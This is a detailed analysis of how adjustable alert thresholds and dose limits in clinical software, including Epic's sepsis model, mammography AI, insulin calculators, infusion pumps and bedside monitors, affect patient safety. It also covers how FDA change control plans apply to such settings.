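The best-studied example comes from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records to many US hospitals. Its first sepsis model scored patients every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by a University of Michigan team, covered 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of them with sepsis. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With an AUC that low, a lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but added many false alerts, and a higher one would have reduced alerts but missed even more patients with sepsis.

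Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the same model at the same threshold of 6 in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model raised an alert in only 4.9% of 145,885 encounters. Its sensitivity was 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and 41.5% over the whole hospital stay. The alert rate at this threshold differed between the Michigan and Texas studies, but their results are not directly comparable because they covered different kinds of patients and defined sepsis differently.

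The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients better than the first, and hospitals can retrain it on their own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had retrained the model. For each system, they found the score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

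| Health system | Score for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% | 0.92 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would probably have missed far more than 40% of its cases. Part of the variation may come from the retraining, which gave each system a slightly different model. A regulator's reviewed range would transfer better between hospitals if it were written as performance, such as "at least 60% sensitivity in local testing," because a range of scores, such as 14 to 37, would not guarantee any particular sensitivity at a given hospital.

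Even the 60% figure overstates sensitivity. Following Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%, and no change to the alert threshold would detect them.

One threshold may not suit every patient within a single health system either. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version of the second model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, without showing the scores to clinicians. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. At 18, sensitivity in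 that group was 69.4%, and more than a third of the patients reached the threshold. The AUC was 0.89 for all patients and 0.75 for the emergency group, whose patients are sicker and more alike. Moving a threshold leaves the AUC unchanged, but using the tool on different patients can change it considerably. A hospital that lowers the minimum age on an alert is also applying it to different patients, so the AUC may differ.

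### Thresholds in other tools

Radiology departments can set thresholds too. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a commercial product that marks suspicious areas scoring above a user-set threshold (60 by default).

Breast screening also shows how a threshold can become outdated. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software at two British screening services, without letting it affect patient care. The team had set the thresholds using images from about 2016. In the first weeks of the trial, which began in late 2023, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Newer scanners were one likely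 cause. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it did not reveal the problem.

The research team then adjusted the thresholds once, with the developer's help, aiming to stay within two percentage points of the human recall rate. The first service met this target, with a recall rate of 6.7% against 4.7% for the human reader. The second missed it, still recalling 10%, more than five points above the human reader.

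Different machines can need different thresholds. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran commercial software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With a single threshold of 23, sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on Philips machines, where the software gave much lower scores. Thresholds of 37, 30 and 16 for the three makes reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% without reducing overall sensitivity, but sensitivity on the Philips machines rose to only 77.1%.

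These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure performance. The Philips group included only 35 cancers. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) measured this kind of advantage in models that detect childhood pneumonia. Using the test set's correct answers to choose the threshold raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by a further 0.083. A hospital that tunes a threshold on last year's patients should therefore check it on new patients.

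Default thresholds deserve the same check. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system that used a fixed threshold of 0.72, which had not been derived from data. At that threshold, the system caught only 12.9% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated. It caught 4.3% of the shorter periods within those stays that preceded deterioration, compared with 35.2% at a threshold of 0.153 that was fitted to the data.

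### Six settings and 729 configurations

Most studies vary only one threshold, but hospitals can adjust several settings together. A tool with all six kinds of safety setting, each with three levels from tight to loose, has 3⁶ = 729 configurations. Testing each configuration on separate patients would be impractical. Estimating a sensitivity of 75% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 288 patients with sepsis. If 2% of patients have sepsis, testing one configuration takes about 14,400 patients, and testing all 729 takes about 10.5 million.

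If loosening a setting never reduces harm, whatever the other five settings are, then the combination with all six at their loosest is at least as harmful as any other. A hospital could reach it from any configuration by loosening one setting at a time, and harm would stay level or rise at every step. A manufacturer that showed this combination to be acceptably safe would therefore have shown that the other 728 are too.

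Testing the settings one at a time does not give the same assurance, because they can interact. Suppose the sepsis alert from the worked example also orders antibiotics, and clinicians at the confirmation step reject nine in ten false alarms and accept every correct alert. With confirmation off, every alert leads to treatment.

| Threshold | Confirmation step | Missed sepsis cases | Unneeded antibiotic courses |
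|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | On | 20 | 98 |
| Lower | Off | 20 | 980 |
| Higher | On | 50 | 29 |
| Higher | Off | 50 | 294 |

Turning off confirmation adds 882 unneeded courses at the lower threshold but only 265 at the higher one. A company that tested this change only at the higher threshold would badly underestimate its effect at the lower one.

The same table shows why the loosest combination may not be the worst. For a sepsis alert, the loosest combination is the higher threshold with confirmation off. It misses the most cases, but the lower threshold with confirmation off produces more than three times as many unneeded courses. The loosest combination causes the most total harm only if a missed case counts for more than about 23 unneeded courses. A manufacturer can avoid choosing this weight by testing the worst combination for each harm separately, which here means testing two configurations.

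The problem is harder when one setting reverses the effect of another. Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it first appears. Suppose a patient who develops sepsis at 7 p.m. scores 62 at noon and 85 at 6 p.m. With a threshold of 60 and eight hours of muting, the alert appears at noon, a nurse dismisses it, and the software stays silent until 8 p.m. With a threshold of 80, the first alert appears at 6 p.m., in time to help. The higher threshold is normally the looser setting, but it works better for this patient.

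Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found evidence of this effect in 31,951 hospitalizations. They applied a threshold of 25 to stored scores from Epic's second model and judged each prediction separately instead of taking each patient's highest score. The average AUC was 0.62 without muting and close to chance, at 0.53, with eight hours of muting. Unlike moving a threshold alone, muting can change the AUC because it removes some predictions from the comparison. The researchers suggest that early false alerts hid later, useful ones. Clinicians never saw these scores, so the study could not show whether an early alert would have led staff to watch a patient more closely.

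Wong and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. A hospital that turned on muting to relieve its nurses might see the benefit immediately but not discover the missed cases until much later.

Testing settings jointly can show whether the effect of one depends on another. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study of a warning tool for pediatric intensive care, compared detection and alert burden across every threshold, with predictions every 1, 2 or 12 hours and alerts silenced for 0, 12 or 24 hours. The 12-hour silence made no difference when the model ran every 12 hours.

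With six settings, a manufacturer can look for interactions between pairs by testing 18 of the 729 possible configurations. A standard statistical design selects the 18 so that they include every pairing of levels for any two settings. These tests could miss a harm that appears only when three settings are loose together, so the manufacturer would still need to consider which combinations are clinically dangerous. The manufacturer could also block some combinations in the software, for example by keeping confirmation on whenever the threshold is low.

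### Evidence for a whole range

A company that has scored its test patients once can calculate the results at every threshold from the same data, so producing evidence for a range of thresholds takes little extra work. If the invented sepsis alert is tested at thresholds of 50 and 70, its sensitivity at 60 must lie between those two results. Sensitivity at 80 can be no higher than at 70, but the tests set no lower limit on it, so they don't rule out a large increase in missed cases.

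Useful evidence would include sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at both ends of the range, with confidence intervals, as well as the number of alerts and the warning time. It would also break the results down by hospital, patient group and, for imaging tools, scanner, because an average across all of them can hide a threshold that fails for one of them, as the single threshold failed on the Philips machines.

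The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on its claim. To show that every setting in a range meets a safety target, it can test each one at the usual 5% significance level, because the claim fails if any setting fails. But if it tries many settings and reports only the best, chance will make the result look better than it is, and the manufacturer needs to confirm it in new patients.

Hospitals would still need to check their own setting. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, recommend testing radiology AI on local data before use, partly so that hospitals can compare thresholds. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework, describes how to do this. The hospital first runs the tool silently at a cautious default. Clinicians who did not design the clinical pathway then review a sample of cases, including extra cases near the threshold. The hospital records its chosen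 value and the reasons for it, and repeats the process after any major change. *ClinGuard* suggests a few hundred cases per unit as a working minimum. This could be far too few for sepsis, because at a rate of 2%, only about six of 300 patients would have it.

Stored scores are not enough to measure the effect of settings that change what people do. They can show which patients would have triggered an alert, but not whether a doctor would have caught a wrong order or how quickly a nurse would have answered a delayed alarm. A guardrail on a generative model may have no score to recalculate. A manufacturer would need evidence from real or simulated night shifts to include "confirmation off at night" in its reviewed range of settings.

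## How have regulators handled adjustable safety limits before?

FDA has cleared many devices with safety limits that a clinician or hospital can adjust, including insulin calculators, infusion pumps and heart monitors. These devices mostly follow written rules, so they are imperfect precedents for a sepsis model, but they show how much evidence FDA accepts for an adjustable limit and what users do with it afterward.

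### UpDoc's adjustable insulin doses

UpDoc is prescription software that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA received the submission and cleared the software 85 days later, on December 23, 2025 (FDA, 2025). Patients report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin doses in a phone app by typing, chatting or speaking. Clinicians write each patient's treatment plan in a web portal.

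That plan contains most of the safety settings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the algorithm for adjusting the dose, the glucose targets, and safety protocols for non-emergency high or low glucose. The software calculates each dose from these parameters. The glucose target may be less flexible than this list suggests, because the company's summary describes a fixed range, such as 80 to 130 mg/dL, that comes with whichever plan the clinician picks.

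UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that FDA cleared in 2019. One d-Nav adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, or slightly under 30% for increases in plans that combine long-acting and mealtime insulin. UpDoc's 20% limit is a default that applies "unless otherwise specified by the HCP" (the healthcare provider). D-Nav raises a dose no more than once a week, while a clinician using UpDoc can allow an increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. FDA thus accepted a device with an adjustable limit as substantially equivalent to one with a limit fixed by the manufacturer.

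These two settings can compound. Suppose a patient starts on 20 units, glucose stays above target, and each increase is the full 20%. After four weeks, the dose reaches about 41 units with weekly increases, or about 103 with an increase every three days. A sensible plan would raise the dose more slowly, and the maximum dose would stop the increases in any case, but this compounding makes the maximum dose the most important limit in the plan.

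UpDoc has some safeguards that d-Nav lacks. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose decreases trigger a clinician review. The software also records every change a clinician makes to the plan.

### What evidence FDA had

FDA marked clinical studies "not applicable" for UpDoc, and the company confirms that it did no clinical testing for the submission. The evidence consisted of human factors studies and software documentation, including a risk analysis and cybersecurity information. In the human factors studies, patients and clinicians who resembled the intended users carried out the critical tasks, and FDA concluded that they could do so without errors that would endanger patients.

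Such studies can show that a clinician can enter a maximum dose correctly, but not how often patients develop dangerously low blood sugar at one maximum compared with another. The range reviewed for UpDoc is therefore one that the company tested as software, with no results from patients at either end. FDA seems to have relied on UpDoc's similarity to d-Nav and on the prescribing clinician to choose a suitable plan.

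A Stanford trial tested a related system, a voice-based assistant for managing long-acting insulin, and ended before UpDoc existed as a company. According to DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), a 2023 paper found that the assistant helped patients reach their best insulin dose sooner and control their glucose better than standard care. FDA does not cite the trial in the decision summary.

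### Two levels of control

UpDoc's clearance included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the company make listed changes without a new 510(k). FDA refers to six categories of change in its summary but numbers only five, and the company also lists five:

1. **Default values and clinical definitions.** The company may adjust the default range for fasting glucose, the number of readings in an average, the maximum configurable insulin dose, and the definitions of symptoms such as those of low blood sugar.
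2. **Insulin products.** It may add newly approved insulins and update dosing ranges to match clinical guidelines.
3. **Dosing features.** It may add carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, and sliding scales, which tie the dose to the current glucose reading.
4. **User interface.** It may add languages and change the layout or appearance of the app and portal.
5. **Data input.** It may collect existing kinds of data in new ways, for example from Apple HealthKit or another glucose monitor.

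The first category creates two levels of control. A clinician chooses a patient's maximum dose within the portal's limits, and the company may change those limits. Suppose the portal accepts maximum doses of up to 100 units. A clinician who wants 120 cannot enter it. If the company raises the limit to 150 under its plan, every clinician using UpDoc can enter 120 the next day, and neither the company nor the clinicians need to ask FDA.

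Under the plan, the updated software must pass all of its automated tests, clinical experts must review the change, and the company must assess whether users could make new errors. Every change must also preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic," which always gives the same dose for the same inputs, and must not alter the core clinical decision-making.

That condition does little to limit the maximum dose, because a calculator that can recommend 150 units is just as deterministic as one that stops at 100. Automated tests can confirm that the software enforces the new limit, but deciding whether that limit is safe takes clinical judgment, which the plan leaves to the company's expert reviewers. FDA's public summary doesn't state the current maximum or a ceiling for future ones, although the full plan may contain both.

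The third category is also hard to reconcile with the conditions, because a sliding scale is a different way of choosing a dose. The company describes the category more narrowly, as expanding workflow options "within the cleared dosing logic." How much the company can change under that description depends on details that only FDA and the company have.

UpDoc must tell users about changes through notices in the portal and app, updated labeling and training materials. When a maximum dose is raised, the notice matters as much as the testing, because a clinician who relied on the portal to reject a mistyped dose of 120 units needs to know that it no longer will.

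### Does UpDoc use a language model?

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that FDA had cleared the first medical device software "that uses patient-facing large language models." FDA's decision summary does not mention language models or artificial intelligence. It names a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and describes voice and text interactions, which a company could build with or without a language model.

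The claim is harder to accept as worded because a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI. UpDoc had received its clearance about nine months earlier.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, offers a partial explanation. Despite its title, it leaves open whether the June announcement concerned the December clearance or a later one. It notes that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google models, according to a 2024 news report, but that FDA's records do not identify a model, version or prompt. It suggests that the language model probably handles the conversation and passes structured facts to fixed dosing rules. If so, FDA might regard the product as a dose calculator with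 a new way of entering data. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a law firm's summary, attributes the claim of being first to the company and does not independently confirm it.

FDA's list of AI devices is unlikely to settle the matter. FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and has said only that it will explore ways to tag devices containing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The public record shows that FDA cleared rule-based insulin software with a conversational interface, but no public document shows that it evaluated a language model.

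Errors in the conversation could still cause harm under fixed dosing rules. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the rules will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. If the target is 80 to 130, repeated errors like this could lead to a dose increase even though 115 needs no change. The clinician's maximum would limit the harm, which is another reason it matters who can change it.

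### Other insulin software

Manufacturers can also fix such limits permanently. An Eli Lilly insulin app that FDA cleared in 2016 allowed no more than 30 units per dose and raised doses by at most one unit a day, according to device records collected by Innolitics. Its labeling restricted it to patients for whom a glucose target of 85 to 114 mg/dL was appropriate. Fixed limits make the range FDA reviewed easy to state but exclude patients who need more insulin.

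Hospital software gives clinicians more freedom. Glucommander recommends insulin doses to bring the blood glucose of hospital patients aged two and over into a "configurable physician-determined target range." Its rules are deterministic, and a clinician gives every dose by hand. If a patient needs more than 500 units an hour, it warns of severe insulin resistance and tells staff to contact the provider in charge.

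FDA's decision summary for the latest version of Glucommander includes a change control plan that goes further than UpDoc's in one respect: it names the widening of a clinical target range as a planned change. It also shows which tests the manufacturer, Glytec, must run for each change. Three of the seven changes concern dosing or its limits in ways that allow a direct comparison:

| Planned change | Software tests | Old patient data | Expert review | Usability tests |
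|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust doses for nutrition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Widen the target range for intravenous insulin | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Make intravenous doses configurable, with override controls | Yes | No | No | Yes |

For the nutrition change, Glytec must rerun past cases with the new calculation and compare glucose results with the baseline, but it does not have to do this when it widens the target range or makes doses configurable. FDA therefore accepted a plan that requires less patient data for loosening limits than for changing a calculation. One argument for this is that a clinician still chooses the target and approves each dose. But past patient data could show how often a wider range would have led to low blood sugar, and Glytec already has to set up that kind of test for the nutrition change.

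EndoTool IV Cloud, which FDA cleared on May 1, 2026, also lets clinicians set the target range. The decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, lists changes to dosing calculations and targeting, but cites an unchanged "core insulin dosing algorithm" as one reason no clinical studies were required. The summary lists no change control plan, so the manufacturer, Glooko, would have to assess a wider limit under the ordinary 510(k) rules. *Glooko Launches EndoTool IV Cloud* (Pennic, 2026) gives a severe low-glucose rate of 0.0013% for the product, but a single figure cannot show how the risk changes with the target a hospital selects.

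FDA classifies all of these products as drug-dose calculators under 21 CFR 868.1890, a regulation for software that predicts lung function. Innolitics notes that the regulation is sparse and lacks the detailed special controls of newer device types. FDA has labeling rules for sepsis software but no comparable list of requirements for a configurable insulin limit, so it has to address the limit in each review.

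### Infusion pumps and their drug libraries

Infusion pumps have a much longer record with adjustable limits. A modern "smart" pump contains a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits that the hospital chooses. The limits can be hard or soft, but a nurse can bypass both by leaving the library and running the pump in basic mode.

A nurse cannot override a hard limit in the drug library, but the hospital can raise it in the next version. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) describes a library of 158 drugs that neonatologists, pharmacists and nurse practitioners built for the newborn intensive care unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. A medication team reviewed the library monthly, and updates came four or five times a year. About 60% of the entries had a hard maximum.

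The researchers examined pump records for more than 370,000 infusion starts from 2014 to 2016. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum and cancelled or reprogrammed the infusion after the other 2,093. Hard maximums stopped 160 attempts, some at many times the permitted dose. The team checked 20 of these attempts by hand and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses could have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing. If that sample was typical, the hard limits caught about 120 real errors in three years.

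*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers far more hospitals, with data on 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All the infusions used one make of pump. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Share overridden | Share of all reprogramming |
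|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Hard limits seem more effective than soft ones in these figures partly because Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as leading to reprogramming, although a nurse could also respond by switching to basic mode. The 7% of soft-limit alerts that nurses did not override still amounted to more than 80,000 changed infusions. An override does not necessarily mean that a nurse ignored a useful warning, since many alerts occur when staff raise a dose deliberately. The data did not include the drug or the patient's condition, so the researchers could not tell which overrides were appropriate.

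Alert and override rates differed widely among hospitals that used their drug libraries equally often, probably in part because the hospitals had set different limits. A manufacturer that tested its pump with one library would not know how the pump performed with another.

Staff may also bypass the safeguard when limits are too tight or the library is incomplete. In the Cincinnati unit, 13% of infusions ran in basic mode, partly because the library lacked some of the fluids that nurses used. The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital where departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time. Staff found some limits too restrictive, so the hospital modified the library to reduce alert fatigue and encourage staff to use it. Loosening limits probably made that library safer overall, because more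 infusions would be checked against it.

A hospital can test its limits before using them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a simulation exercise that did this for a newborn intensive care unit. The researchers turned the unit's own reports of medication errors into 226 test cases, including rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and mix-ups between drugs. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 and 3.5 kg, to see which errors the proposed soft limits would catch.

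FDA's response focused on manufacturers. In 2010, after safety problems with pumps, FDA began an initiative to add requirements for manufacturers, encourage better devices and raise awareness among users (FDA, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*). FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) then set out what a submission should contain, with sections on alarms, safety controls, inspections before clearance and surveillance afterward. In its summary of that guidance, the regulatory information company RegDesk lists the drug library, pump log and alarm handler among the software features manufacturers should describe.

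FDA also regulates software that manages infusion safety, including algorithms that reduce drug errors, as a class II device. It reviews the mechanism that enforces a limit, while each hospital chooses the limit's value. Thousands of hospitals change their drug libraries several times a year, so FDA probably could not review every value.

### Alarm limits on patient monitors

Bedside monitors give staff even more freedom to adjust limits. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) analyzed a month of records from five adult units with 77 beds at a university hospital in San Francisco. The default heart rate limits were 50 and 130 beats per minute. Of 461 patients, 337 had a total of 23,624 heart rate alarms.

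Staff changed the limits for 51% of those 337 patients, after a median of 17.9 hours. The typical change was only five beats per minute for the upper limit and one for the lower, and it did not significantly reduce the number of alarms. In one case, staff moved a lower limit from 50 to 48, and 41 more alarms followed in under three hours. Some changes were much larger, with upper limits raised by as much as 60 beats per minute.

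The hospital let bedside staff change the limits but not silence heart rate alarms, and only the biomedical engineering department could change the alarm volume. The limits also returned to the default whenever a new patient took the bed, whereas a sepsis threshold of 80 stays in place until someone remembers to change it.

Hospitals have loosened the defaults themselves too. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes how a 56-bed medical intensive care unit did so. The unit began trying to reduce alarms after a national patient safety goal on clinical alarms was announced in 2013. In 2014, it silenced alarms for a common type of extra heartbeat, leaving only a visual signal. In 2016, it lowered the blood oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounds from 10 to 15 seconds. Each change is small, but the last two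 act together, because a patient's blood oxygen has to fall further and stay low longer before anyone hears an alarm.

Evidence that such changes help is mixed. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, cites a project in which adjusting heart and breathing rate limits by about 15% led to up to 43% fewer alarms that needed no action, but it urges caution about the underlying studies. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found that new defaults and a training session did not resolve alarm fatigue in a cardiac unit.

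An alarm count is also a poor measure of safety. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a better-designed project at the Mayo Clinic. The team tried different oxygen alarm limits and delays in cycles of 30 patient-days, and kept the treatment target at 90% to 95% throughout. It tracked both the number of alarms and the time babies spent within that target, so it could see whether fewer alarms coincided with worse oxygen control.

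### Imaging software with adjustable thresholds

Imaging tools would be a closer precedent, because they combine a learned model with a threshold. The mammography product with a default threshold of 60 shows that manufacturers do let users adjust the threshold. It is much harder to establish how FDA has reviewed adjustable thresholds. Inclusion on FDA's AI device list does not depend on whether a device's threshold is adjustable, and FDA cautions that the public summaries omit most of the information an application may contain. If a summary reports sensitivity at one threshold, the reviewers may or may not have seen results at others. The insulin and pump records are therefore better evidence of FDA's practice, even though the technology is less similar.

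### What carries over to a learned model

In all the better-controlled devices, the adjustment has limits, the manufacturer or hospital decides who may make it, and the device keeps a record.

| Device | Who adjusts it | What bounds the adjustment | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Trained clinicians | The maximum configurable dose | Changes to the treatment plan |
| Infusion pumps | A hospital team sets limits, and nurses can override soft ones | Hard limits, unless the nurse uses basic mode | Alerts and the nurse's response |
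| Heart monitors in San Francisco | Bedside staff set limits, and engineers set the volume | No silencing, and a reset for each new patient | Alarms and the limits that triggered them |

A manufacturer could build all three into the invented sepsis alert under existing law. It could stop the settings screen at 70, let only named administrators change the threshold, and log each change with the date and the person responsible.

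The settings differ mainly in what they guarantee. If a clinician caps insulin at 40 units, the software will not recommend more than that, whatever the hospital. A sepsis threshold gives no such guarantee, as results from the four health systems using Epic's second model showed. A reviewer can check a dose cap with a few test cases at the boundary, but needs results from patients to check a threshold.

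This is also why UpDoc's condition about deterministic logic would not transfer well. A trained sepsis model whose parameters no longer change is usually deterministic too, because the same patient data produce the same score. An insulin rule is easy to review because a clinician can read it and work out the dose by hand, which nobody can do for a model with 115 inputs.

Logs are also less informative for a learned model than for a pump. When a nurse overrides a pump's soft limit, the pump records both the warning and the override, so researchers could measure override rates across millions of infusions. But when a hospital raises a sepsis model's alert threshold, patients who score between the old and new thresholds no longer trigger alerts. The log will show that the setting changed but not which patients it affected, unless the software also stores scores below the threshold and someone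 later compares them with diagnoses.

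## Can a change control plan cover settings that users control?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers changes that the manufacturer makes, so it can determine which settings a hospital may choose from, but not which one the hospital picks. A manufacturer can partly control that choice by writing a local test into the plan and keeping a setting locked until the hospital passes the test.

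### What the law allows

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may set conditions, including performance requirements for the changes and a requirement to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

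The section applies to devices in general, but FDA's detailed advice is for devices that use AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that this guidance stays close to the 2023 draft but covers all AI, not only machine learning. The edition FDA reissued in August 2025 recommends the same three parts and applies to the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the reissued edition also describes when a change still needs a new submission.

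The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once FDA authorizes it. FDA warns in the 2024 edition that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded," which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's submission, and its decision has to cover every planned change. If FDA and the company cannot agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it and FDA can still authorize the device. Changing the plan later usually requires another submission.

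A company that uses a device with a change control plan as its predicate must compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. The changed version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k).

### The three parts of a plan

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it, how often the company expects to make it, and the performance expected afterward. FDA recommends limiting the description to a small number of specific changes that the company can test.

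The manufacturer must say whether each change is automatic or manual. The software makes an automatic change by itself, as when a model keeps learning from new patients. A manual change needs a person to act, review or decide at some step. FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these changes can go.

The company must also say whether a change will be global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning it depends on the hospital or the patient. For a local change, the company must explain which local conditions justify it. A threshold that suits one hospital's patients fits the description of a local change well.

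The **modification protocol** sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, including how the company will inform users. The company sets its acceptance criteria in advance and keeps its test data separate from its training data. If a change fails the criteria, the company records the failure and does not make the change. It may retest only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

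FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed over several updates.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests control those risks. For a higher sepsis threshold, the manufacturer would estimate how many more cases the device would miss and explain why the reduction in false alarms justifies missing them.

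### When a manufacturer can use its plan

A manufacturer may use its plan if the change is on the list and the manufacturer follows the protocol. It then documents the change in its own records and releases it without asking FDA.

If the change is not on the list, the ordinary rules apply, and the company works through the questions in FDA's guidance on software changes. If the change is on the list but the company has not followed the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because a plan contains only changes significant enough to require one. For example, if a protocol calls for testing on 300 patients with sepsis and the company tests on 200, it has departed from its plan even if the results are excellent.

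FDA also limits which changes a plan may contain. They must keep the device within its intended use and, for a cleared device, substantially equivalent to its predicate. They should be intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. They should generally leave the indications for use unchanged, although FDA may accept narrow exceptions, such as naming another compatible device.

FDA gives three kinds of change that may be suitable for a change control plan: better performance through retraining, new or altered inputs, and certain changes in use, such as adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. FDA does not name alert thresholds but says its list is not complete. In its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives threshold adjustments as an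 example of what a plan is for.

### What a plan can do for a hospital's choice

When a hospital moves the invented sepsis alert from 60 to 68, nobody has to submit anything, so a plan has nothing to authorize. Delegates at a February 2026 workshop similarly thought that performance changes not caused by a change to the product probably belong under post-market surveillance or local governance, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*.

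The manufacturer can still plan changes to the options it gives hospitals. It could widen a range, for example by raising the highest permitted threshold from 70 to 80. Plans for insulin software already allow similar changes. UpDoc's plan lets the company raise the maximum configurable dose, and Glucommander's lets Glytec widen a target range.

It could also change a setting's default value. This may affect more patients than widening the setting's range would, because some hospitals never change the default.

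Adding a setting is harder to plan. A new option to mute repeated alerts would interact with the threshold, so the company would have to test the two together. FDA recommends testing planned changes individually and together, which would catch some of these interactions.

Local adaptation comes closest to covering the hospital's own decision. The manufacturer describes how a hospital can qualify for a setting, and the software makes the setting available once the hospital meets the criteria. The hospital still chooses the value, but only from those that have passed a test on its own patients.

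FDA expects a planned change to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Raising a threshold is hard to reconcile with this expectation because it cannot increase sensitivity. The manufacturer would have to argue that reducing alert fatigue makes the alert work better overall, or that sensitivity stays above an acceptable minimum.

A change control plan probably could not include two of the other loosened settings in the sepsis example. Lowering the minimum age would extend the alert to patients FDA did not clear it for, and removing the confirmation step would probably change the intended use.

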